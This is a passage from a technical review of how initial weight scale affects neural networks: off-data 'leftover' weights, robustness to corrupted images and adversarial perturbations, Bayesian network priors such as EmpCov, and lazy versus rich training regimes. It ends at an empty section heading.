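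Melamed and colleagues found the same pattern with 25 points on a plane in three dimensions, and with a five-layer network on the original seven points. In the five-layer network, small initial weights produced a boundary almost perpendicular to the data line, so moving off the line hardly affected the prediction. The runs with small initial weights also used learning rates two to ten times as high, but this probably matters little for the comparison because every network was trained to the same margin (the smallest output in favour of the correct class).

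In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784-dimensional inputs. One dataset was random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and the other was MNIST, with each image projected onto the 32 directions along which the digits vary most, so that the other 752 directions were exactly off-data. They divided only the first layer's initial weights by various factors. After training, they attacked 200 randomly chosen points and measured how large a perturbation it took to change each point's predicted label.

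They ran each attack within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network more robust to perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace. This fits the theory well, since training sets the weights only along data directions. The smaller initial weights are also unlikely to have changed robustness in general, because attacks within the data subspace would then have been affected too.

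These are adversarial attacks, though, and random noise of the same length changes the output much less through the leftover weights. In the two-layer network from the theory, with 752 off-data directions, half its units active and the standard β of 1/28, the off-data gradient has a length of about 0.7. A prediction with 99% confidence corresponds to an output of 4.6, so to a first approximation an attack of length 6.6 in the worst direction is enough to cancel it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every off-data direction is about twice as long, at 13.7, but typically changes the output by only 0.35.

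With initial weights ten times as large, the same noise would change the output by about 3.5, which is enough to matter. If this estimate holds for ordinary classifiers, leftover weights do little harm under random noise at standard scales but considerable harm at much larger ones. Initializing below the standard scale would then mainly help against adversarial attacks, or against corruptions that happen to align with the leftover weights.

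### Directions that are nearly constant

Real datasets rarely have directions with as clear a lack of variance as the projected MNIST images do. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10. Most of the remaining directions still have a little variance, so their weights do receive gradients.

Weights along directions in which the training data barely varies learn slowly. In the linear model of Advani and Saxe, the influence of the initial weight along a direction fades as e^(−λt/τ). Here λ is the variance of the data along that direction, t is training time, and τ depends on the learning rate. If the data's standard deviation along one direction is a hundredth of that along another, its variance is a ten-thousandth, and the initial weight's influence takes 10,000 times as long to fade. He, Tsai and Ward prove a similar rule for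 deep linear networks near the solution. Over a training run of normal length, the weight along a nearly constant direction can therefore behave much like one that training never changes.

If training goes on long enough, the final weights can be worse than the initial ones. The network fits chance correlations between the labels and tiny variations in the input, which takes large weights. He, Tsai and Ward bound the final weight along a given direction by a constant times 1/(σ√n), where σ is the inputs' standard deviation along that direction and n is the number of training examples. This bound allows very large weights when σ and n are small. Starting with small weights doesn't prevent this once training has replaced the initial values, though stopping early can help.

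When the data are curved, a direction that leads away from the data at one image may run along the data at another, and training then changes the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave the extension to curved data as an open problem. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which applies their analysis to language, adds that nobody can compute the exact number of off-data dimensions for a real dataset. If the data are curved, standard methods for finding flat subspaces may count some off-data directions as part of the data.

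### Later layers, convolutions and other corruptions

The theorems fix the second layer for simplicity, but in practice the later layers also train and can amplify the leftover weights. He, Tsai and Ward show this for deep linear networks whose layers start in balance. If the initial weights are small, the network's off-data sensitivity typically grows during training, because the later layers grow to fit the task and multiply whatever the first layer passes on. Sensitivity to the data grows faster, so the leftover part still becomes relatively less important. Their equations also imply that dividing every initial weight in an L-layer network by 10 divides the off-data sensitivity by 10^L before training, but only by about 10 afterwards, provided the learned part dominates.

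Later layers can also have leftover weights. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for changes to one layer's weights that leave the outputs on the training images the same, using MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. In the second and third layers, such changes made up 16–64% of the weight dimensions. Directions missing from the layer's inputs accounted for only 0–7%. Most of the rest arose because ReLU units were inactive on many images.

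Lanzillotta and Hofmann then tested whether these changes altered the outputs on unfamiliar inputs. About 99% of the dimensions still had no effect when the inputs were pure noise, and at least 96.7% had none when the inputs were the training images plus photographs of house numbers. This suggests that leftover weights matter less in later layers than in the first. However, their networks received images reduced to 256 dimensions, so much of the off-data noise may never have reached the first layer.

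Convolutional networks have far fewer off-data directions in the first layer than fully connected networks. A filter multiplies every patch of the image, so none of its weights belongs to a single always-black pixel. Izmailov and colleagues show that the argument applies to patches instead of whole images, so a filter keeps its initial value along a direction only if no patch in any training image varies along it. A 5 × 5 filter on greyscale images has only 25 directions, compared with 784 for a fully connected unit on MNIST. Shifting a digit sideways produces nearly the same set of patches, so the leftover weights of a convolutional network barely affect its response to the shifted image. Gaussian noise, however, adds variation along all 25 directions.

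Brightening can harm a convolutional network even if training changes all of its weights. Adding c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to each of the filter's outputs, which can push a ReLU's input below zero across the whole image. On MNIST-C, the brightness corruption raises the average pixel by 1.44 standard deviations, and fog raises it by 0.89. Since the training images contain both blank and inked patches, training changes the sum of each filter's weights, so small initial weights do not guarantee that the sum stays small.

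## What do Bayesian networks show about weights left at random values?

Bayesian inference also gives leftover weights random values, so Bayesian neural networks offer a second way to study these weights. On some corrupted images, Bayesian networks do much worse than ordinary ones. Izmailov and colleagues traced part of the problem to leftover weights and reduced it by changing the distribution of the first layer's weights.

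A Bayesian network starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(w) that describes which weights w are plausible before any data arrive. A common prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance α². Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood p(D|w), the probability of the training labels given the weights, to produce the posterior:

p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) · p(w).

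To classify a new image x, the network averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving each setting its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

This is the Bayesian model average. In practice, researchers draw perhaps a hundred settings of the weights from the posterior and average their predictions.

Ordinary training instead searches for one good setting of the weights. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the setting with the highest posterior density. With a normal prior, it minimizes the training loss plus an L2 penalty of ‖w‖²/(2α²), so SGD with weight decay approximates it.

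### Why some weights keep their prior distribution

Let u be the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image, and let r stand for all the other weights. The value of u never affects the output on a training image, so the likelihood depends only on r. If u and r are independent under the prior,

p(u, r|D) ∝ p(D|r) p(r) · p(u).

Lemma 1 of Izmailov and colleagues shows that the posterior splits into two factors, and the factor for u is its prior. Every draw from the posterior therefore gives u a new random value with standard deviation α, while the MAP solution sets u to zero, the peak of its prior.

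Proposition 2 extends the result to every off-data direction. The proof uses Melamed and colleagues' rotation to turn the off-data direction into a single input that is always zero, so Lemma 1 applies. Proposition 3 does the same for the image patches in convolutional layers.

In a linear model, averaging over draws cancels out these random values. Moving the input a distance t along an off-data direction changes each draw's output by a random amount with mean zero, so the average prediction does not change and only its uncertainty grows.

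ReLU units break the cancellation. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is zero on the clean image and the move adds a random amount with standard deviation tα. The unit cuts off the negative half, so its average output rises from zero to tα/√(2π), or about 0.4tα. Izmailov and colleagues prove that when t is large enough, the class that a typical draw predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image at all. The average is then a vote among networks that ignore the digit. (The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded, which is only approximately true under a normal prior.)

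### Accuracy on corrupted images

The most accurate method for drawing from the posterior is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Each draw took 512 specialized processors about an hour. The average of 720 draws outperformed an ensemble of 50 SGD-trained networks on clean images. On CIFAR-10-C it did worse than every other method they tried, and at high severities it did worse than even a single SGD network.

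The largest reported gap is on the most severely pixelated images, where the Bayesian average had 44% accuracy and the SGD network had 69%. On clean images, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points ahead.

The SGD figure may be somewhat too high. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, reran the SGD baseline with five seeds and got lower average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than the original paper, which they think used only one seed. Still, 25 points is about ten times the standard deviation between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found for pixelated ImageNet photos.

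Methods that closely imitate HMC also tend to be sensitive to corruption. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) describes an ensemble that came closer to the HMC posterior than regular ensembles did, but was more sensitive to corruption than they were, though less so than HMC itself. In *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024), a learned sampler with predictions similar to HMC's held up under mild corruption but was the least accurate method under heavy corruption.

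Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with the same fully connected network they used in their initialization sweep. They included mean-field variational inference, an approximation that takes less compute and gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 3.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
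| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

(The paper labels the first row's data "CIFAR-10", but the accuracies match clean MNIST.)

HMC trails MAP by 27 points on Gaussian noise and 28 on brightness, but by only about 5 on motion blur. The theory predicts a large gap for noise, because noise adds variation in every direction, including those missing from the training data.

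The mean-field result also makes sense. If two pixels are always equally bright, the exact posterior fixes the sum of their weights but lets the difference vary freely. Independent distributions can't express that, so the approximation has to constrain both weights. A pixel that is exactly zero is an exception, because its weight can take the full spread of the prior without affecting the fit to the data. But black pixels had a nonzero value after normalization, so the exception probably didn't apply here.

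Brightness is harder to explain, because leftover weights can't be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. The MAP network's leftover weights are close to zero, yet its accuracy roughly halves when images get brighter, and is 18 points lower than the mean-field network's.

### Noise in chosen directions

A more direct test of the theory adds noise only in chosen directions. Izmailov and colleagues computed the principal components of the MNIST training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the first-layer weights drawn by HMC followed the prior distribution almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

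They then added Gaussian noise to the test images along either the 50 components with the highest variance or the 50 with the lowest. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the high-variance components. The MAP network was very robust to noise along the low-variance components, but the Bayesian average was not. This is the best evidence in the paper that weights left at random values cause harm, because a general weakness in the Bayesian network would have shown up in both tests.

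Very small training sets provide a second check because they leave many directions without data. With 50 training digits, accuracy on clean test digits was 53.4% for the Bayesian network and 66.4% for MAP. With 100, it was 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000, both methods reached about 90%.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation, that HMC draws fit the training data less well than SGD solutions do, and that averaging the draws' predictions makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. As evidence, they sampled from a "cold" posterior, proportional to (p(D|w)p(w))^(1/T) with temperature T = 0.001, which concentrates on weights that fit better. This closed the gap to SGD on noisy MNIST digits.

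But cooling also shrinks the leftover weights. Raising a normal density to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so at T = 0.001 the leftover weights become about 32 times smaller. The result therefore fits both explanations, and the experiment resembles one with smaller initial weights. At T = 0.01, which makes the leftover weights ten times smaller, Izmailov and colleagues later found gains on some kinds of noise, losses on brightness and stripes, and no significant improvement on average.

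Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also varied the prior's scale, but narrowing it didn't close the gap to SGD. This is weak evidence against small initial weights, because a prior constrains every weight permanently, while a weight that starts small can grow during training if fitting the data requires it. A prior that is too narrow prevents the network from fitting the data well, which lowers accuracy even on clean images.

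### Changing the shape of the prior

Since useful weights need room and leftover ones don't, Izmailov and colleagues made the prior narrow only in some directions. Their EmpCov prior (for "empirical covariance") draws the weights of each first-layer unit from

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, ε is a small positive constant and α now sets the overall scale. Along a principal component with variance σᵢ², the weights have prior variance ασᵢ² + ε. If the images never vary in some direction, only ε is left. The other layers keep an ordinary normal prior, and for a convolutional layer Σ is the covariance of image patches.

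The EmpCov prior made the fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 competitive with ensembles of ten MAP networks. The gains were largest for noise and for shifts to a different dataset. But the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior helped mainly with noise. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It barely changed on fog and brightness and fell slightly on stripes.

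Fog and brightness corruptions shift a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. Under the prior in these experiments, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sum of a 5 × 5 filter's 25 weights has a standard deviation of 0.5. This network's first layer has only six filters, and the brightness corruption would then typically shift each one's output by about 0.72.

EmpCov does little about this, presumably because MNIST patches range from fully blank to mostly inked. That makes average brightness a high-variance direction, along which EmpCov lets the weights vary widely.

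The SumFilter prior favours first-layer filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It multiplies the usual normal prior by a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with long tails), centred on zero, over the sum of each filter's weights. With this prior, the convolutional network did much better on fog and brightness, and matched or beat MAP on all the MNIST-C corruptions except impulse noise and the edge filter. It did not improve under Gaussian noise. The fully connected network improved only on fog and brightness.

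No single prior shape was best for every kind of corruption. Izmailov and colleagues also tried priors whose variance falls by a constant factor from one principal component to the next. A faster drop in variance helped with Gaussian noise and zigzags but hurt with fog and shifted digits.

EmpCov can also favour the wrong features. In one test, ten pixels revealed the label in every training image but not in the test images. The fully connected Bayesian network had 90.8% accuracy with an ordinary normal prior and 87.0% with EmpCov. The misleading pixels varied a lot across the training images, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them.

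### Later replies

Wang and Aitchison showed that EmpCov is equivalent to using an ordinary normal prior and multiplying the inputs by Σ^(1/2), which shrinks the inputs along directions in which the training images vary little. They pointed out that Zellner's g-prior, an older prior from statistics, does the opposite and allows larger weights in low-variance directions. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, where such directions are probably uninformative, and that the g-prior suits data whose useful features have very different scales.

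ShiftMatch adjusts the test signals at each layer of a trained network so that their mean and covariance match those of the training signals. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, this raised the accuracy of the HMC average by 24.6 points, compared with 13.1 for a single SGD network and 12.4 for an ensemble. With ShiftMatch, HMC and the ensemble performed about equally well.

Correcting only the inputs was much less effective than correcting every layer, which suggests that fixing only the first-layer weights would miss part of the problem. Unlike EmpCov, however, ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted test images.

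Another approach is to make the classifier less certain. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, discuss a classifier with one input that hardly varies in training. How much this input matters can't be learned from the data, so they argue that the classifier should become less certain when the input takes a new value. They designed a prior to do this, which depends on the test input as well as the training inputs. Setting the weight to zero, as MAP does, is also a guess. It works for border pixels because they have nothing to do with which digit is in the image.

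### How far the comparison with initialization goes

For weights left at random values, a Bayesian prior acts much like an initialization. SGD without weight decay leaves these weights with their initial distribution, just as Bayesian inference leaves them with their prior distribution. If the prior matches the initialization, these weights have the same distribution under both methods.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) discusses extremely wide networks trained with squared error from random initial weights. Such a trained network is generally not a draw from any Bayesian posterior. It becomes one if only the last layer is trained, or if a suitable random function that stays fixed during training is added to its output.

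The scales also differ, since the prior standard deviation of 0.1 in the MNIST experiments is about twice the He scale for 784 inputs and five times PyTorch's default. HMC's poor results therefore come from networks with larger leftover weights than an ordinary network would have, while the MAP baseline's weight decay pushes such weights towards zero. A typical network trained without weight decay should fall in between. In the sweep over b, a standard deviation of 0.1 would lie between the two largest settings, so these experiments provide little evidence about scales below the standard one.

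An ordinary network also has only one draw of the leftover weights, so averaging can't reduce their effect. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a single HMC draw had about 20% accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. In the later paper, the average of 90 draws had 43.2% accuracy with the same architecture and noise. Averaging doesn't always help, though. On brightened digits, accuracy was 23.7% with 10 draws and 23.4% with 1,200.

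The whole 20% can't be attributed to leftover weights, because HMC also randomizes the useful ones. A cleaner experiment would take a trained MAP network, replace only its leftover weights with random values of different sizes, and measure accuracy on MNIST-C.

### Data-shaped initial weights

One could apply the idea behind EmpCov to an ordinary network by drawing its first-layer weights from N(0, αΣ + εI). The weights that training leaves at their random values would then start near zero, while weights along the main data directions would start at a normal size, so training shouldn't slow down as it can when every weight is tiny. No published study appears to have tried this and tested the result on corrupted images.

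*Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) also uses data to set initial weights, but it aims to make all weights learn at about the same rate. It uses principal components to make a layer's initial outputs uncorrelated and equally variable, which requires larger weights along components with less variance. If one component's standard deviation is a hundredth of another's, its weights must be 100 times as large, whereas EmpCov would make them about a hundredth as large. The method uses only the leading components, which may keep it from amplifying the directions in which the data vary least.

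In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) took the covariance from trained filters instead of from images. They drew new filters from a normal distribution with that covariance, then replaced the measured covariance with a simple formula that needs no trained network. The formula often raised accuracy by more than a percentage point on clean CIFAR-10 images and in short ImageNet training runs.

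Neighbouring weights in their filters are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are in natural images. These filters might therefore respond less to pixel noise than filters with independent weights, but this would need testing. New networks initialized with the covariance of trained filters learned faster at first than networks with uniform initial weights, but the advantage soon faded. Any benefit in off-data directions should last longer, at least without weight decay.

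## Why have small initial weights been argued to aid generalization?

A second argument for small initial weights is that they lead training to find simpler functions, which do better on new data. If the initial weights are large, a network can often fit the training data by changing each weight only slightly, so its hidden units respond to nearly the same random patterns as before training. If the initial weights are small, they have to grow many times over, and the hidden units come to respond to patterns that matter for the task. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

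### Lazy training and the linearized network

Let θ stand for all of a network's weights and θ₀ for their initial values. Near θ₀, the output is approximately

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input x. The slopes ∇f(θ₀, x) act as a fixed set of features of x, and training only chooses how strongly to use each one.

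This makes the linearized network a kernel method, which compares a new input with every training input using a fixed measure of similarity. That measure is the neural tangent kernel, which for inputs x and x′ equals ∇f(θ₀, x)·∇f(θ₀, x′). Every network stays close to its linearization at the start of training. In the lazy regime it stays close until the end, while in the rich regime the slopes, and therefore the kernel, change substantially.

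Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, explained why a large scale makes training lazy. They compared how much one small gradient step lowers the loss with how much it changes the slopes. Training is lazy if the loss can fall a long way while the slopes barely change. For squared error, this holds when

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ is the initial error, Df contains the slopes, and D²f measures how fast the slopes change as the weights move.

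Multiplying the output by α multiplies both Df and D²f by α, which divides the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² by α. If the initial output is zero, the initial error stays the same and κ falls as 1/α. Otherwise, the initial error eventually grows with α and cancels this reduction. Experimenters can make the initial output zero by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α, and the scaled output differs from the linearized network's by the same order. The proof covers both shallow and deep networks, provided the slopes change smoothly with the weights. Enlarging every initial weight of a bias-free ReLU network has the same effect as scaling up its output, apart from the speed of training.

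They also tested the effect on artificial data with 100 input dimensions. A network with three hidden ReLU units produced the labels, and a network with 50 hidden units learned from 1,000 examples. Its test error rose with the initial scale until it levelled off at the error of the linearized network. This task favours rich training, because the network only has to find three directions in the input space. (Their lazy image classifiers also did worse than ordinary ones.)

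### Width and output scale

A wide network can train lazily even at an ordinary output scale, because each unit has to contribute only a little to the change in output. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks with the output α(f(θ, x) − f(θ₀, x)). They varied the output scale α and the number h of units in each hidden layer, and found that whether a network trained lazily depended on √h·α.

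One explanation compares how fast a network's hidden units change with how fast the network fits the data. Early in training, the weighted sum entering a hidden unit changes at a rate of about 1/(√h·α), where h is the network's width and α is the scale. Lazy training fits the data in a time that doesn't depend on h or α. If √h·α is much larger than 1, the network therefore fits the data before its hidden units have changed much. If √h·α is much smaller than 1, the hidden units have to change. The boundary is at an α of about 1/√h, so quadrupling the width moves a network towards the lazy regime as much as doubling α does.

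This is a scaling argument, not a proof, but measurements by Geiger and colleagues support it. When they plotted the relative change in the kernel against √h·α, the results for networks of different widths fell on the same curve.

Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, proved that training is lazy as the width goes to infinity if the initial output scale grows as any positive power of the width. Their proof covers fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations. They left small initial weights to a later paper.

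The regime also affects how a network fills gaps in its training data. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) trained a model to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix from 60 of its 100 entries. Every row of the true matrix was a multiple of the same row. The model represented the matrix as a product UVᵀ, where U and V each had k columns and entries initialized randomly with variance α².

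When α²k was well below 1, the model recovered the simple structure and used it to fill in the missing entries. When α²k was well above 1, the missing entries kept their random initial values. Small initial weights did more here than shrink those random values, because entries in the same row or column share weights, so the observed entries provided information about the missing ones. The training images provide no such information about a first-layer weight on an always-black pixel.

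### A network with an exact solution

Woodworth and colleagues worked out exactly how the initial scale affects the solution in a very simple network. The network predicts w·x, where each coefficient is

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Training adjusts the weights uᵢ and vᵢ by gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error. These weights all start at α, so every coefficient wᵢ starts at zero. The network is called a diagonal linear network because each hidden unit is connected to only one input. Like ordinary linear regression, it can represent only linear functions, but it learns them differently.

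Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises with wᵢ. By the chain rule,

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so a weight that has grown also grows faster. The solution is uᵢ = αe^(zᵢ/2) and vᵢ = αe^(−zᵢ/2), where zᵢ is −4 times the accumulated value of gᵢ over training. Subtracting the squares gives

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(zᵢ).

Since gᵢ is a sum of errors multiplied by input values, zᵢ = Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ, where xₙᵢ is feature i of training example n and νₙ depends on the accumulated error on that example.

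If α is large, a small zᵢ is enough to fit the data. For small z, sinh(z) is about z, so w is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Of all the solutions that fit the data, this one has the smallest Euclidean norm, √(Σwᵢ²). If α is tiny, fitting the data requires large values of zᵢ, where sinh grows exponentially. Modest differences in zᵢ then become huge differences in wᵢ, so a few coefficients are much larger than the rest. As α approaches zero, the network approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|wᵢ|. This solution tends to be sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero.

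Theorem 1 covers every α in between. If training reaches zero error, it selects the exact fit that minimizes

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s·arcsinh(s/2).

The function q(s) is close to s²/4 for small s and grows like |s|·ln|s| for large s, which produces the two limits. The proof derives Q from the formula for wᵢ. At the weights that minimize Q while fitting the data, the derivative of Q with respect to each wᵢ must have the form Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ, which is zᵢ. Inverting the formula gives zᵢ = arcsinh(wᵢ/(2α²)), and integrating this derivative gives Q.

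### One training example and a shifted input

Suppose the training set has only one example, x = (2, 1) with y = 2. Every pair of coefficients with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it perfectly. The diagonal network ends at w₁ = 2α² sinh(2ν) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(ν), where ν is the value that makes them fit the example.

Now the second feature changes sign, so the network has to predict the label of (2, −1). The table shows its prediction and its error under two possible sets of true weights, both of which fit the training example. The correct answer is 2 if the true weights are (1, 0) and −2 if they are (0, 2).

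| Initial weights α | Final w₁ and w₂ | Prediction for (2, −1) | Error if the truth is (1, 0) | Error if the truth is (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 and 0.010 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 and 0.097 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 0.803 and 0.394 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 3.21 |
| Very large | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The network with small initial weights is nearly right if only the first feature matters. If only the second matters, both networks are badly wrong, and the one with small initial weights has the larger error. It also has the larger error if the true weights are spread over both features. Of all the true weights that fit the training example, α = 0.01 gives a smaller error than a very large α only when the weight on the first feature is above about 0.9.

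The case for small initial weights under distribution shift therefore depends on an extra assumption that the features a sparse solution keeps have a stable relationship with the label. We can't confirm this from the training data. In the example, the network relies on the first feature because it has the larger value and can fit the label with a smaller coefficient. Measuring that feature in units four times as large would change the training input to (0.5, 1), and the sparse solution would then rely on the second feature. For the same reason, the network could rely on a spurious feature that is large and predictive during training.

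None of these theorems covers shifted data. Woodworth and colleagues do show a benefit on new data from the same distribution, in a regression problem with d random features of which only r affect the label. The sparse solution needs a number of examples proportional to r·log d to generalize well, while the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to d. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples versus 1,000, ignoring constant factors. This benefit also requires the true function to be sparse.

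### How small the weights have to be

In the worked example, the unwanted coefficient w₂ ends up about as large as α because the second feature is half the size of the first. If the two features are closer in size, the network needs far smaller initial weights to separate them. With a training input of (2, 1.9), w₂ is roughly α^0.1 for very small α, so reducing it to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻²⁰.

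Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for some problems, getting close to the sparse limit requires exponentially small initial weights, whereas moderately large ones suffice for the Euclidean limit. The requirement for the sparse limit is less strict in diagonal networks with three or more layers, where the initialization scale α needs to shrink only polynomially.

Very small initial weights also slow training, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale that still generalizes well. In their experiments with ReLU networks, He initialization was just below the scale at which training became lazy. If this holds more widely, the argument is a stronger reason to avoid initial weights larger than the standard scale than to use smaller ones. However, the boundary depends on width, and training can be lazy in a very wide network even with standard initial weights.

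The theorem also assumes squared error, which a network can reduce to zero with weights of finite size. Larger scores can always reduce classification losses such as cross-entropy further, so the weights can keep growing. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that a network trained for infinitely long reaches the rich solution even from arbitrarily large initial weights. In practice, training stops much sooner, so the result depends on both the initial scale and how far training lowers the loss.

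### Condensation of hidden units

The diagonal network has no activation function, but small initial weights also simplify some nonlinear networks. In *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied networks in which hidden unit k contributes aₖσ(wₖ·x) to the output. The vector wₖ now holds the weights entering the unit, aₖ is the unit's output weight, and σ is a smooth activation such as tanh, which is close to the identity near zero.

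When all the weights are tiny, the output is nearly zero and the error on each example is simply its label with the sign reversed. The equations for gradient descent then reduce to

dwₖ/dt ≈ aₖz and daₖ/dt ≈ wₖ·z, where z = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ

and N is the number of training examples. The vector z is the same for every hidden unit. All the weight vectors therefore grow along the same line, some towards z and some in the opposite direction, until their random initial parts are comparatively small. This clustering of weight vectors is called condensation. In ReLU networks, each unit responds to only some of the examples, and the weight vectors can gather around several directions.

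ReLU units that point in exactly the same direction can be merged into one without changing the network's function, so a condensed network with 1,000 hidden units can behave like one with only a few. Chen and colleagues argue that this improves generalization, because bounds on error on new data are tighter for simpler functions.

The analysis covers only the start of training in two-layer networks, and the units may separate again later. The shared direction z also includes any feature that correlates with the label in the training data, whether or not that correlation holds under a distribution shift.

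### Relative scale between layers

Two networks whose initial outputs are equally small can still train in different regimes, depending on how the weights are divided between layers. The simplest case is a diagonal network, where each feature's coefficient is the product of an input weight u and an output weight v. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), the regime depends on 2(u² + v²). For a given product uv, this quantity is smallest when the two weights are equal, and about five times larger when one weight is ten times the other, which moves the network towards the lazy regime. In simulations with a sparse true function, balanced initial weights gave the lowest test error.

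In ReLU networks, it also matters which layer is larger. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analysed a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. As in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, the difference

δ = a² − ‖w‖²

stays constant throughout training. If δ is large and positive, the incoming weights are the smaller ones and their direction changes quickly. If δ is large and negative, their direction hardly changes, and the network fits the data mainly by adjusting a.

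In a linear network with one hidden unit, a large positive δ makes training lazy because the gradient of the output with respect to w is a·x, and a barely changes. A large negative δ produces a lazy phase followed by a slow rich one. Only balanced weights, with δ near zero, lead to rich training from the start.

ReLU networks behave differently because the direction of w determines which inputs activate the unit. With a large positive δ and a small overall scale, the weights move only a short distance, but the pattern of active units changes rapidly. This changes the kernel, so training is rich and fast. With a large negative δ, the pattern stays fixed and training is lazy, at least if there are enough hidden units to fit the data. Kunin and colleagues repeated Chizat and colleagues' experiment with artificial labels and got the lowest test loss when the overall scale was small and the first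 layer started smaller than the second.

Their analysis of ReLU networks covers only two-layer networks, and they name deeper nonlinear networks and the randomness of SGD as gaps in the theory. Even so, it makes experiments that change only the first layer harder to interpret. Enlarging that layer and shrinking the output layer to compensate increases the leftover weights but also makes training lazier, and either could lower accuracy on corrupted images. When Melamed and colleagues divided only the first layer's initial weights, they probably made training richer too. But richer training alone wouldn't easily explain why robustness improved so much more off the data subspace than within it.

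Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks with many hidden units and several outputs. They assumed that the initial weight matrices satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where I is the identity matrix and λ measures the imbalance between the layers. When λ is near zero, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and its final internal features reflect the structure of the task. In the exactly balanced case, this is true even if the weights start large. When λ is far from zero in either direction, the network usually trains lazily and learns all the patterns at about the same rate. The layer that starts large then stays nearly independent of the task, while the smaller layer adapts to it. If the input and output sizes differ, one sign of λ leads instead to a lazy phase followed by a rich one.

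Rich training does not make these networks more robust to noisy inputs. Dominé and colleagues show that after training converges, the expected loss under random input noise is the same for every λ. They assume that the training inputs vary equally in all directions, so only one linear function fits the data best, and both regimes reach it. In linear networks, the regime can affect robustness to input noise only if several functions fit the training data equally well, as with the single example (2, 1).

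## Do experiments show that small initial weights generalize better?

Initial weights far above the standard scale often hurt accuracy on ordinary test data. The evidence that going below the standard scale helps is much weaker, and some fully connected image classifiers do better when training is lazy. None of the experiments in this section measured accuracy on corrupted images, so they are only indirect evidence of how initialization scale affects it.

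### Pure memorization with sine activations

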